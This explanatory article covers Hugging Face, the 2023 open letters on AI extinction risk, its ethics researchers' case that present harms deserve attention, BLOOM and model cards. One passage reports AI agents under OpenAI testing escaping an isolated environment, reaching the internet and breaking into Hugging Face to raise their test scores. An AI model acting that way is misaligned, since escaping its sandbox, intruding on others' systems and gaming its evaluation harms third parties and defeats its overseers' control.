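# Hugging Face, open science and the dispute over AI extinction risk

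## Hugging Face, its ethics researchers and the 2023 warnings

Hugging Face is a New York company that runs a website where developers share artificial intelligence (AI) models and datasets. Three French entrepreneurs started it in 2016 as a chatbot for teenagers, and it has since become the largest public library of AI models. Since 2023 several of its ethics researchers, above all Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni, have argued that warnings of human extinction distract from the damage AI already does. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, makes a related case for letting anyone download AI models. Their opponents include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All of them signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

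*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity dies out, or survives but permanently loses control of its future. *Present harms* are the damage AI does now, such as biased loan decisions, surveillance of crowds, training on writers' books without their consent, and pollution from the power plants that supply data centres. A person can believe in both. The dispute is mostly about the *extinction framing*, which presents possible human extinction as the main reason to worry about AI or to regulate it. Someone can reject that framing and still accept that there is some chance of catastrophe.

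### The company

Delangue and Julien Chaumond, an engineer, arrived in Manhattan in the summer of 2016 for a start-up programme at the venture fund Betaworks. They wanted to build a chatbot less boring than Apple's Siri. According to Mint's *The ‘deeply nerdy’ founders behind Nvidia’s $13 billion bet on hugging face*, a Wall Street Journal story, they put the name of their favourite emoji on the application as a placeholder and never changed it. Thomas Wolf, a physicist who had become a patent lawyer, joined them the following spring as chief science officer.

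Other accounts of the founding differ. *Hugging Face, the French start-up that became AI's warehouse*, an AFP report on TechCentral.ie, says all three men founded the company in New York, where Delangue already lived. Mint's *Hugging Face founders each worth $1.8 billion after Nvidia deal*, which draws on Bloomberg, says it started in Paris. The Journal's version is the most specific. The Paris version may come from the founders' time at Station F, a start-up campus in a converted Paris rail depot, where they arrived in 2017.

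Hugging Face's founders and much of its staff are French, but its headquarters are in Brooklyn and its largest investors are American. French politicians nonetheless treat the company as partly French. Shortly before the American chipmaker Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, voiced concern about American takeovers of start-ups with roots in France and Europe.

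The chatbot did not last. In 2018 Google released a new version of its transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, and Wolf told his partners he would spend the weekend making an open-source version for the programming tools most AI researchers used. By Monday it had spread widely, and about six months later the founders told investors they needed a new business. As models grew, developers needed somewhere to store them, so Hugging Face built a site that Mint compares with GitHub, where programmers share code. Hugging Face now hosts more than two million models and has 18 million users, according to TechCentral.ie.

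A trained model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine the model's output. *Open weights* means that a developer lets anyone download these numbers, with or without the training data and code. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models instead.

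Downloads from Hugging Face are free. The company earns its money mainly from data storage, renting out computing power to run models, and tools for managing AI. Its last funding round, in 2023, raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Salesforce led the round, and Google, Amazon and Nvidia also invested, so companies that sell closed models own part of the best-known platform for open ones. In late 2025 Hugging Face turned down a further $500 million from Nvidia. According to Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars*, it did not want one dominant investor able to sway its decisions. Hugging Face also has a commercial stake in the policy argument, because it gains storage and computing customers as more developers publish open models.

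### BigScience and BLOOM

*Open science*, in AI, means research whose data, code, models and methods other people can inspect and reuse. It requires more than open weights, since outsiders can learn little from a model's parameters about what went into it. Hugging Face's main example is BigScience, a research collaboration it hosted from January 2021 to May 2022, and the resulting language model, BLOOM.

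A large language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, which enables it to translate, summarise and answer questions. By 2021 only wealthy organisations could afford to train one, and until shortly before BLOOM most of them did not release their models. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) argued that this excluded most researchers from the work and led to most models being trained primarily on English text. Before BigScience, they wrote, the volunteer group EleutherAI was the only non-corporate body developing large language models outside China.

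The project began when GENCI, the French agency for scientific computing, granted it time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Hugging Face and French researchers in language technology formed the core group, then invited others to join. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, including linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists as well as computer scientists, and hundreds of them contributed directly to the project's releases. Although the project started in France, the largest national group came from the United States. Participants chose among 30 working groups, each with chairs who organised one part of the work, and the organisers encouraged people to join several. Participants also drafted an ethical charter that committed them to inclusivity and diversity, openness and reproducibility, and responsibility.

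BLOOM has 176 billion parameters. Its training text came from 498 datasets totalling 1.61 terabytes, in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The team published the model and its code under the Responsible AI License, together with reports on how they had made each component. In their own evaluation, the model performed competitively on a wide range of tests. Because the project was open, Luccioni was later able to calculate the model's carbon footprint.

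BLOOM supports the case for open science because it is good evidence that a large, loosely organised group can build such a model in public and document the work as it goes. But the project depended on computing time donated by a government, so it is weaker evidence that other groups could do the same whenever they chose.

In November 2022, four months before the first of the two open letters that started the dispute, Le Scao and colleagues also listed the social problems they saw with large language models: the expense that keeps most researchers out, carbon emissions whose effects fall hardest on disadvantaged communities, and the concentration of decisions in a few mostly industrial institutions. They added that public narratives driven by industry can inflate expectations of the technology and so skew research and policy priorities. These concerns are all about present harms or who holds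 power over the technology. The ethics researchers around Hugging Face therefore had these priorities before the dispute began.

### The ethics and policy staff

The most important people here are Mitchell, Luccioni, Giada Pistilli, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman. The BLOOM paper lists all five as contributors under "Broader Impacts", its heading for work on the project's effects on society. When BigScience ended, some of its participants at Hugging Face wanted to continue that kind of research, and the company's Machine Learning and Society team began in June 2022. The team studies the social and legal side of AI, and Hugging Face's *Machine Learning and Society* page lists shaping public policy among its tasks. In a post on the team's first three years, Hugging Face (2025) gave "Start from the AI we see" as a leading principle, meaning that the team chooses research questions based on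 what developers are doing on the platform. This is a sensible rule for useful research, but a team that follows it will tend to study harms that have already appeared rather than systems nobody has built yet.

Margaret Mitchell, the best known of the five, led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru for three years. In 2020 they wrote a paper now famous as "Stochastic Parrots", a nickname for programs that string words together without understanding them. It argued that large language models entrenched social inequality, partly because companies had put size ahead of safety. Both women say Google then forced them out. TIME also reports Google's account, that it fired Mitchell for violating its code of conduct and that Gebru resigned. Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face and still held that post when she spoke at a conference in Cairo in early 2026, according to The Indian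 Express' *‘Ethics precedes regulation’*.

Sasha Luccioni was born in Ukraine, grew up in Toronto and studied in France. After a short time at Morgan Stanley, she spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher under Bengio at Mila, the Montréal AI institute he founded. They worked on a website that used AI-generated images to show people their own neighbourhoods in a changed climate. Le Devoir's *Une chercheuse en IA au service de l’environnement*, a feature from the newspaper's marketing side, quotes her calling Bengio one of the most big-hearted people she has met. She became AI and climate lead at Hugging Face, then left in 2026 to found the Sustainable AI Group in Montréal with Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at Salesforce. The firm advises companies on the environmental impact of the AI they buy, and BetaKit names Mila among the organisations it already works with.

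Giada Pistilli has also left Hugging Face. A philosopher with a doctorate from the Sorbonne on the ethics of conversational AI, she helped chair the BigScience group on ethical and legal questions, then spent nearly four years as the company's principal ethicist. Her duties included overseeing the site's content moderation policy, according to her contributor page at Tech Policy Press, which still lists her at Hugging Face. Pistilli writes on her website that she is now on the science team at Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops language models.

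Yacine Jernite helped to organise BigScience and has written with Mitchell and Pistilli on how ethical charters, licences and technical documentation can support one another. Irene Solaiman came from OpenAI, where she started and led research on bias and social impact and led public policy. Aspen Digital's *Irene Solaiman*, an undated profile, lists her as head of global policy at Hugging Face.

Solaiman's research includes *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. People who fear extinction often regard alignment as the central technical problem, since a very capable system with the wrong goal could do enormous damage. The ethics researchers use the word with a different emphasis. Pistilli works at Mistral on cultural and multilingual alignment, which raises the question of whose values a model should reflect. Mitchell told TIME it was "great"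 that companies wanted systems aligned to human values, but said their approach was mathematically oversimplified and that they didn't grasp that people hold different values.

Two of the five have left, so the phrase "Hugging Face's view" can mislead. Mitchell speaks for herself in interviews, and Delangue speaks on stage as an executive with a business to run. A submission to a government agency under the company's name commits the company. These positions overlap a good deal, but one researcher's attack on the extinction framing is not company policy.

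### The two open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. The letter warned of "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". More than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed it, but few people from the leading AI laboratories did.

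Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a 22-word statement that called "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I." a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatures. The signatories included the heads of three AI laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio also signed. They share a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google that month, he said, to speak more freely about the dangers. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed by the day of release.

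Several people at Hugging Face had ties to people or companies involved in the 2023 warnings. Bengio had supervised Luccioni, Solaiman had worked at OpenAI, and Mitchell had left Google on bad terms.

The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, and that the aim was to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He also called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. Brevity won signatures that the pause letter had not, but it left the sentence with no account of how AI might kill everyone, no estimate of how likely that is and no demand that any laboratory do anything differently. The statement is strong evidence that many well-informed people took the danger seriously in 2023, but it does not settle whether they were right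 to. Sceptics at the time replied that the technology was too immature to threaten humanity and that biased and incorrect answers were the more pressing problem.

Altman had been more specific elsewhere. In the same month he told a Senate subcommittee that advanced AI needed government intervention, and with two colleagues he proposed an international safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also supported requiring the makers of the largest models to hold a government licence. Such a rule would affect a laboratory with a legal department differently from a volunteer collaboration like BigScience, which had published a 176-billion-parameter model less than a year before.

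## The ethics researchers' case against the extinction framing

The pause letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper among the research behind it. Three days after the letter came out, the paper's authors publicly rejected the letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the reply, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. It appeared on the website of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). Mitchell wrote as one of the paper's authors, not on behalf of Hugging Face.

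The four researchers accepted parts of the letter. They had themselves proposed systems for tracing and watermarking synthetic media, and they agreed that unelected technology leaders should not decide the future of AI. But they rejected the emphasis on imagined "powerful digital minds". They blamed it on *longtermism*, the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. In their opinion, this outlook leads people to ignore that AI companies are already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

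They also wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms, which was too strong. The letter called for watermarking, a remedy for synthetic media, and asked whether society should automate away all the jobs (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a study of the two sides' complaints about each other, describes the objection as one about disproportionate attention, a claim that is easier to defend.

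### Diverted attention

Sasha Luccioni, then at Hugging Face, called the pause letter "essentially misdirection" in a comment to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reprinted on the blog Birchtree. She wanted more transparency about training data and what language models can do, and laws on where and when companies may use them. She also responded to the letter that April in a WIRED essay, *The Call to Halt ‘Dangerous’ AI Research Ignores a Simple Truth*.

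Critics made the same complaint about the extinction statement in May. DAIR recirculated its March reply the day the statement was released, and Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute, said that hypothetical dangers were distracting the public and regulators from concrete ones, according to PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Columnists still make the argument. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) lists job losses and environmental damage from data centres among the harms that extinction warnings obscure.

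The argument depends on three premises: that attention, research money and legislators' time are limited; that talk of extinction draws them away from present harms instead of adding to the total concern about AI; and that the work it displaces is worth more than the work it encourages. Few people would deny the first, but the other side disputes the second. According to Bristow and colleagues, some people who worry about extinction deny that their cause receives more resources, and the two groups disagree about how far one's gain is the other's loss. Researchers have since run experiments on the question.

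Mitchell also made a moral argument, quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". A wealthy engineer has as much reason as anyone to fear extinction, but is unlikely to lose a job application to a biased program or spend his days filtering violent text for low pay. If people rank dangers by their own exposure, a field run by affluent people will tend to put extinction near the top. This explains how a ranking could become skewed, but it cannot show that the ranking is wrong, because extinction would also kill the people Mitchell wants to protect.

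Dan Hendrycks, who organised the May statement, replied that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. This answers the charge that he is indifferent to present harms, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that the extinction framing diverts attention from them, because his statement called for making extinction risk "a global priority", which by definition means putting it ahead of something else.

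Part of this disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on the odds of catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues associate concern about extinction with utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations. They associate the ethics researchers with egalitarian and prioritarian values, which give extra weight to people who are already badly off. A prioritarian can accept that extinction would be the greater loss and still hold that people suffering an injustice today have the stronger claim to additional funding.

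### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

Critics of the May statement object that listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war makes a hypothetical danger seem as credible as real ones. Epidemiologists have counted the dead of past pandemics, and two cities have suffered nuclear attack, but nobody has observed an AI system that could exterminate humanity. Readers who see all three risks in one sentence may assume that the AI risk is as well established as the other two, although the sentence contains no argument for this.

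The March reply had noted a similar problem in a footnote. The pause letter had listed eugenics among technologies that are "potentially catastrophic", but eugenics is a real practice that has done harm since the nineteenth century and continues to do so. Listing it with possible harms played down the actual harm it does. The May statement had the opposite effect, since it gave more weight to a possible harm by grouping it with actual ones.

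Hendrycks extended the nuclear comparison, likening the moment to the warnings of the atomic scientists and quoting J. Robert Oppenheimer's remark that the world would not be the same. Oppenheimer was recalling the first atomic bomb test, which he had witnessed in 1945. The physicists could measure that bomb's yield and calculate what a larger one would do, but no one can yet do the same for a superintelligent machine.

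Still, the objection proves less than it may seem to. A nuclear war that ends humanity is also hypothetical, and governments rightly plan for it. The statement's list was also about priority, which a danger can deserve before it has killed anyone. The objection makes the statement less persuasive, but it has no force against someone who supplies the missing argument and explains how AI could cause a disaster on that scale.

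### Harms that already have victims

Luccioni argued for attending to present harms in her 2023 TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*. She began with an email from a stranger who told her that her work would end humanity. She then gave three examples of harms AI was already causing and presented a tool that could help with each.

Her first example was carbon emissions. She had led a study of BLOOM, the BigScience model, which found that training it used as much energy as 30 homes use in a year and emitted 25 tons of carbon dioxide, which she compared to driving a car five times around the planet. Turing Post puts that distance at about 200,000 kilometres, which works out to roughly 125 grams per kilometre, a plausible figure for a small petrol car. She said that other models of similar size emitted far more, and that technology companies were neither measuring nor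 disclosing their emissions. She had helped create CodeCarbon, a program that runs alongside training code and estimates its energy use and emissions.

Luccioni's example on copyright was the difficulty of proving that a company had trained on an artist's work. Artists need that evidence to sue, but the datasets are too large to read. Spawning.ai, an organisation founded by artists, built a search tool called "Have I Been Trained?" to solve this problem. Luccioni searched for herself in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and text, and found two photographs of herself among many that were probably of other women called Sasha. Hugging Face worked with Spawning.ai on ways for people to opt in to or out of such datasets.

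Luccioni's last example was bias. According to Video Highlight's *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, a summary of the talk, she told the story of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly accused her of carjacking after a face-recognition system misidentified her.

Investigators typically start a face-recognition search with an image from a crime scene. Software compares the face with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. It can return somebody who looks similar even if the person who committed the crime is not in the database. If investigators treat that resemblance as an identification, an innocent person has to prove she was elsewhere. Luccioni noted that common systems perform much worse for women of colour than for white men, so women of colour are misidentified more often.

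Mitchell told The Indian Express in early 2026 that marginalised people appear less often in training data "from the get-go", and that models are therefore worse at predicting the outcomes those people need. She gave the example of healthcare, where she said systems fail disproportionately for women, particularly Black women in the United States. She also attributed biases affecting Indians to data dominated by American English speakers.

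The Woodruff case shows why these researchers call present harms tractable. A developer can measure error rates for each group before selling the software. A police force can require independent evidence before arresting anyone based on a match, and a legislature can ban the practice or hold someone liable for mistakes. None of these steps depends on a theory of machine intelligence. Those who sold the system and those who relied on it are also responsible for what happened, and the March reply insisted that responsibility belongs with people and never with the software.

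One case cannot establish how common such errors are, but Luccioni's other evidence on bias is broader. She studied image generators with Christopher Akiki, Mitchell and Jernite, and Turing Post reports that they found the same biases in different models. Their Stable Bias Explorer lets anyone see the pictures these models produce for various professions. Most of the pictures for "scientist" show white men.

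The case is weakest in its claim that these harms can be reduced now. Mitchell said in 2026 that developers continue to deploy biased systems despite years of publicity. Knowing how to reduce a harm does not give a company a reason to do it. This is a good argument for regulation, but it means the extra attention the ethics researchers want may achieve less than they hope.

A defender of the extinction framing will reply that a documented harm can still be smaller than the risk of extinction. Even a one per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths. This argument depends entirely on the probability, which the ethics researchers deny anyone can estimate.

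### Studying a system that does not exist

In the TED talk, Luccioni said that she did not know what would happen in ten or twenty years, and that "nobody really does". This supports the argument that researchers cannot tell a good safeguard against a future superintelligence from a useless one, because they have nothing to observe. To reduce a risk, researchers normally observe and measure it, change something, and check whether the change helped. Luccioni could do this with BLOOM because it existed and its developers had kept records.

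Others have made the same complaint about forecasts. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, said that predictions of AI extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that no one can test. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, a September 2026 article in the newsletter Big Technology, calls the percentages guesswork that looks mathematical because it is expressed as a number.

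But people can study parts of the problem. Vermeer and his colleagues themselves examined three ways in which AI might help to end humanity, through nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that all three would require human action and face serious obstacles, though they could not rule extinction out. Their result favours the sceptics, but their study is also evidence against the claim that such research is impossible.

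The argument has also weakened since 2023 because researchers now have at least some small failures of control to study, which Luccioni's audience that year did not have. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing *AI agents*, systems that carry out a series of actions with tools and little human direction, in what it believed was an isolated environment. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* recounts that the agents found a flaw in an internal service, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to get material that would raise their test scores. The damage was nowhere near an extinction, and commentators disagree about whether the incident showed anything more than careless engineering, but investigators can examine the logs and test a fix.

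Luccioni said that tools for tracking AI's effects might make future models more trustworthy, more sustainable and "maybe less likely to kill us, if that's what you're into". Behind the joke is a serious claim that disclosure rules and independent testing would be useful whichever danger turns out to be larger. Bristow and colleagues likewise found that the two groups support many of the same policies.

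### How Mitchell and Luccioni differ

Luccioni comes to the subject through the climate. AlgorithmWatch's *Community Building* (2023), an interview with her and her colleague Irene Solaiman, says she considers the climate crisis the greatest global challenge. For her, talk of a speculative danger therefore competes directly for attention with one that has decades of measurements behind it. Her remedies are mostly measurement and disclosure, which allow a company to choose a smaller model or a cleaner source of power.

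Mitchell is more concerned with power. She asked in her comment to Reuters whose priorities the pause letter served, and the March reply called for a say for immigrants facing "digital border walls", artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. She is also more sceptical about the technology. Perrigo's TIME profile, *Margaret Mitchell*, places her in a third camp between optimists and pessimists, which thinks AI is less powerful than many people claim. This position has held up less well than the rest of her case. The profile summarises "Stochastic Parrots" as saying that systems like ChatGPT are little more than high-powered autocomplete, a description that is hard to reconcile with software that broke out of a test environment and into another company's servers.

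Both have continued to work on the same subjects since 2025. Mitchell told The Indian Express that one of the most pressing risks of 2026 was people's inability to tell fact from fiction. Generated material now passes for real, and people caught on real footage can claim that it was generated. The March 2023 reply included synthetic media among its harms, so she can say that events have proved her right on this point. She also called for encryption that even its provider cannot break, and described her work at Hugging Face on "gating", which requires users to register and give a reason before they can download a model.

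Luccioni's website lists a second TED talk, from October 2025, about how to do AI better. Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, an article on the launch of Luccioni's advisory firm, blames the commercial boom for the neglect of sustainability. If that is right, it complicates the argument that talk of extinction diverted attention from the subject, since companies racing to build data centres had reasons to ignore their emissions anyway.

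### Who gains from the warnings

Mitchell's most contentious claim, as Perrigo summarizes it, is that talk of the end of the world helps the companies that promote it. This seems odd, because companies do not usually advertise that their products could kill their customers. The argument relies on three separate benefits to the companies.

One explanation the critics give for the extinction warnings is publicity. They argue that a machine that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful, and that investors and customers want powerful machines. Baker called the May statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared its signatories to a man in a quarrel who shouts "hold me back!"

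The extinction framing also benefits companies by shifting blame away from them. The March reply argued that describing software as a mind makes it seem responsible for its own output. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an agent "goes rogue", the company that made it then seems less responsible.

The third is influence over regulation. A law about future superintelligence may not cover products already on sale. The licences Altman supported for the largest models would also favour established laboratories. Mitchell told Reuters that the pause letter's priorities benefit supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors include the Musk Foundation.

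The argument does not require anyone to be lying, since an executive may sincerely fear extinction and still choose words that raise the company's share price. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper on the field's vocabulary, defines *strategic polysemy* as exploiting a word's several meanings for financial, rhetorical or ideological gain, whether that gain is deliberate or merely foreseeable.

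The warnings of autumn 2026 revived the dispute. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent. Bender, one of Mitchell's co-authors, complained about how news outlets were deciding who counted as an expert. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* develops her point, arguing that reporters treat people from the industry with awe, whether they promise paradise or doom, and label critics as sceptics. Gebru, another of Mitchell's co-authors, appeared on a podcast in November and argued that the data centres are not really necessary. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduced the episode by asking whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing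 scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

But a claim can serve its speaker's interests and still be true. Those interests matter when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. This was a weakness of the May 2023 statement, which gave no reasons and so depended on the standing of its signatories. Readers were entitled to discount the signatures of executives with models to sell, but they had less reason to discount Hinton's, since he had resigned from Google.

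The companies' recent behaviour is also hard to explain as publicity. Big Technology argues that the warnings invite hearings and pauses in data-centre construction just when the laboratories need growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. The newsletter concludes that if this is marketing, it is "a massive failure". It adds that individual whistleblowers can benefit from speaking out, through book deals and podcast appearances, although this does not make them wrong. Politicians have responded to the warnings. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

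Some firms now ask for limits on themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He also proposed giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes the cynical suspicion that calls for a slower pace come from a wish to cut spending on a race that nobody can win. A slowdown that binds every laboratory would save them all money and keep the current leaders in front, so a company's support for one is weak evidence of sincerity. Accepting a limit alone is much better evidence, because it gives the company's rivals an advantage. Admitting outside evaluators comes closer to this than calling for an industry-wide slowdown does.

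Anthropic warned in the leaked prospectus for its share offering that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity", the Los Angeles Times reported. A prospectus is a poor place to advertise, but companies list every conceivable danger in one because investors can sue over a risk that went unmentioned. The warning therefore reveals little about what Anthropic's directors believe.

Mitchell and Luccioni are open to the same suspicion. Hugging Face has a commercial stake in light rules for open models, and Luccioni's new firm sells advice about environmental harms that she has spent years publicising. Her motives don't make the figure of 25 tons of carbon dioxide for BLOOM too high, and other people can check it from the project's published records. The executives' motives likewise have no bearing on how likely extinction is, but they are a good reason to ask for more than the executives'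 word and to look closely at the rules they propose.

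## Model cards and documentation as a way to hold developers to account

Mitchell and her colleagues want developers to publish what a model is for, what data they trained it on and which people it works poorly for. Their main tool is the *model card*, a short standard document that accompanies a model. Mitchell designed it at Google with eight co-authors, including Gebru. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that electronics manufacturers supply datasheets showing how a component performs under different conditions, while people choosing a machine-learning model had nothing comparable. Researchers had found bias in commercial systems only after companies had deployed them. Joy Buolamwini, for example, discovered as a graduate student at MIT that commercial face-recognition software failed to detect her own face.

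### The parts of a card

The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. The first, *model details*, covers who built the model and when, its version and type, and where to send complaints. In *intended use*, the developer lists the tasks and users the model is meant for, and the uses that are out of scope. The researchers borrowed the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is a notice that a model is not for texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

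*Factors* are things that might affect how well the model performs, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera that took a picture and the light in the room. If a developer knows that a factor matters and has not tested it, the card should explain why. *Metrics* are the measures of error, together with the decision threshold, which is the score above which the software declares a match. Changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other, so the choice favours some people over others. Police running a surveillance system want it to miss few suspects, while the people it watches want few false alarms.

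The *evaluation data* and *training data* sections describe the data the developer used to test and train the model. Mitchell and colleagues asked for less detail about training data because a company may regard it as proprietary. In that case, the developer should at least describe how different groups are represented in it. This was a sensible concession in 2018, but training data has since become one of the things companies disclose least about. *Quantitative analyses* give the test results, split by the chosen factors. The last two sections, *ethical considerations* and *caveats and recommendations*, cover the risks the developer considered and the groups missing from the tests.

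The paper includes a sample card for software that detects smiles in photographs. The researchers recommended the software for "fun applications" and warned against using it to infer emotions. In their tests, it often labelled older men as smiling when they were not. They also noted that the test photographs had no labels for race or skin type, which other researchers had already linked to errors.

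### Why one error rate is not enough

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to report results for combinations of groups as well as for single groups, and they used an American court case to explain why. Emma DeGraffenreid was one of several Black women who sued General Motors for discrimination and lost in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job.

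An average can hide the same pattern in software. Suppose a company compares photographs of 1,000 innocent people with a picture of a suspect and counts the false matches. The figures below are invented.

| Group | People tested | False matches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |
| Men | 750 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Women | 250 | 14 | 5.6% |
| White people | 750 | 15 | 2.0% |
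| Black people | 250 | 14 | 5.6% |
| White men | 550 | 11 | 2.0% |
| White women | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Black men | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Black women | 50 | 10 | 20.0% |

The software has the same error rate for white men, white women and Black men, and ten times that rate for Black women. A police force that saw only the overall figure would expect about three false matches for every 100 innocent people. If it also saw the separate figures for sex and race, it might wrongly conclude that the software is somewhat worse for all women and all Black people.

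The company tested only 50 Black women, so the figure of 20 per cent is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 33 per cent. The proposed card would include such intervals where possible. A card can also mislead without containing a false statement. If the company had left those 50 women out, it would have found 19 false matches among 950 people and could have reported an error rate of 2 per cent for men, women, white people and Black people alike.

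### Cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face adopted the format after Mitchell joined. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a card on the site as a text file with a machine-readable header. The standard template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers may leave them blank. Hugging Face also offers a graphical tool for writing cards, so that people who cannot program can contribute. The company's own user study found that people had most trouble writing about a model's limitations and proper uses.

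Datasets on Hugging Face have cards too. The idea is closely related to "Datasheets for Datasets", a proposal by Gebru and others that Mitchell and colleagues cite as the companion to their own. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML* surveyed all 7,433 dataset cards then on the site.

People can learn more about a dataset by examining it than by reading a description. Hugging Face's work with Spawning.ai dealt with images, and its researchers also helped build a search tool for ROOTS, the text collection behind BLOOM, which let anyone check whether it contained a phrase or name. In *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell*, her remarks to a Democratic caucus discussion on AI, Mitchell (2023) argued that measuring the data beforehand gives developers control over what a system learns. She also said that documentation improves the work because people take more care when others will look at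 it.

### How well developers fill them in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of model cards on Hugging Face. It covered all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022 and found that only 32,111, or about 43 per cent, had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

Most of the cards were incomplete. Three-quarters described the model's training, but only 17.4 per cent had a section on limitations, 15.4 per cent on evaluation and 2 per cent on environmental impact. The 100 most downloaded models had better cards, but only 39 per cent of these discussed limitations. The share of cards with a limitations section fell between 2020 and 2022.

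Developers who did report test results tended to give a single figure for the whole test set. Most cards therefore lacked the information that Mitchell and her co-authors had invented them to provide. Software automatically generated about 85 per cent of the few environmental sections, which suggests that developers disclose more when it takes no effort.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether model cards affect downloads. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each took about 40 minutes. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

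Downloads of the 16 models rose by 29 per cent, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect on the 26. This explanation is weak, because the three weeks after each upload included the holiday, which would have affected the comparison models too. The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, puts the experiment in its supplementary figures and discloses that two of its authors worked for Hugging Face. The experiment offers slight evidence that a good card makes a model more popular, but it could not show whether people who read the cards chose more suitable models.

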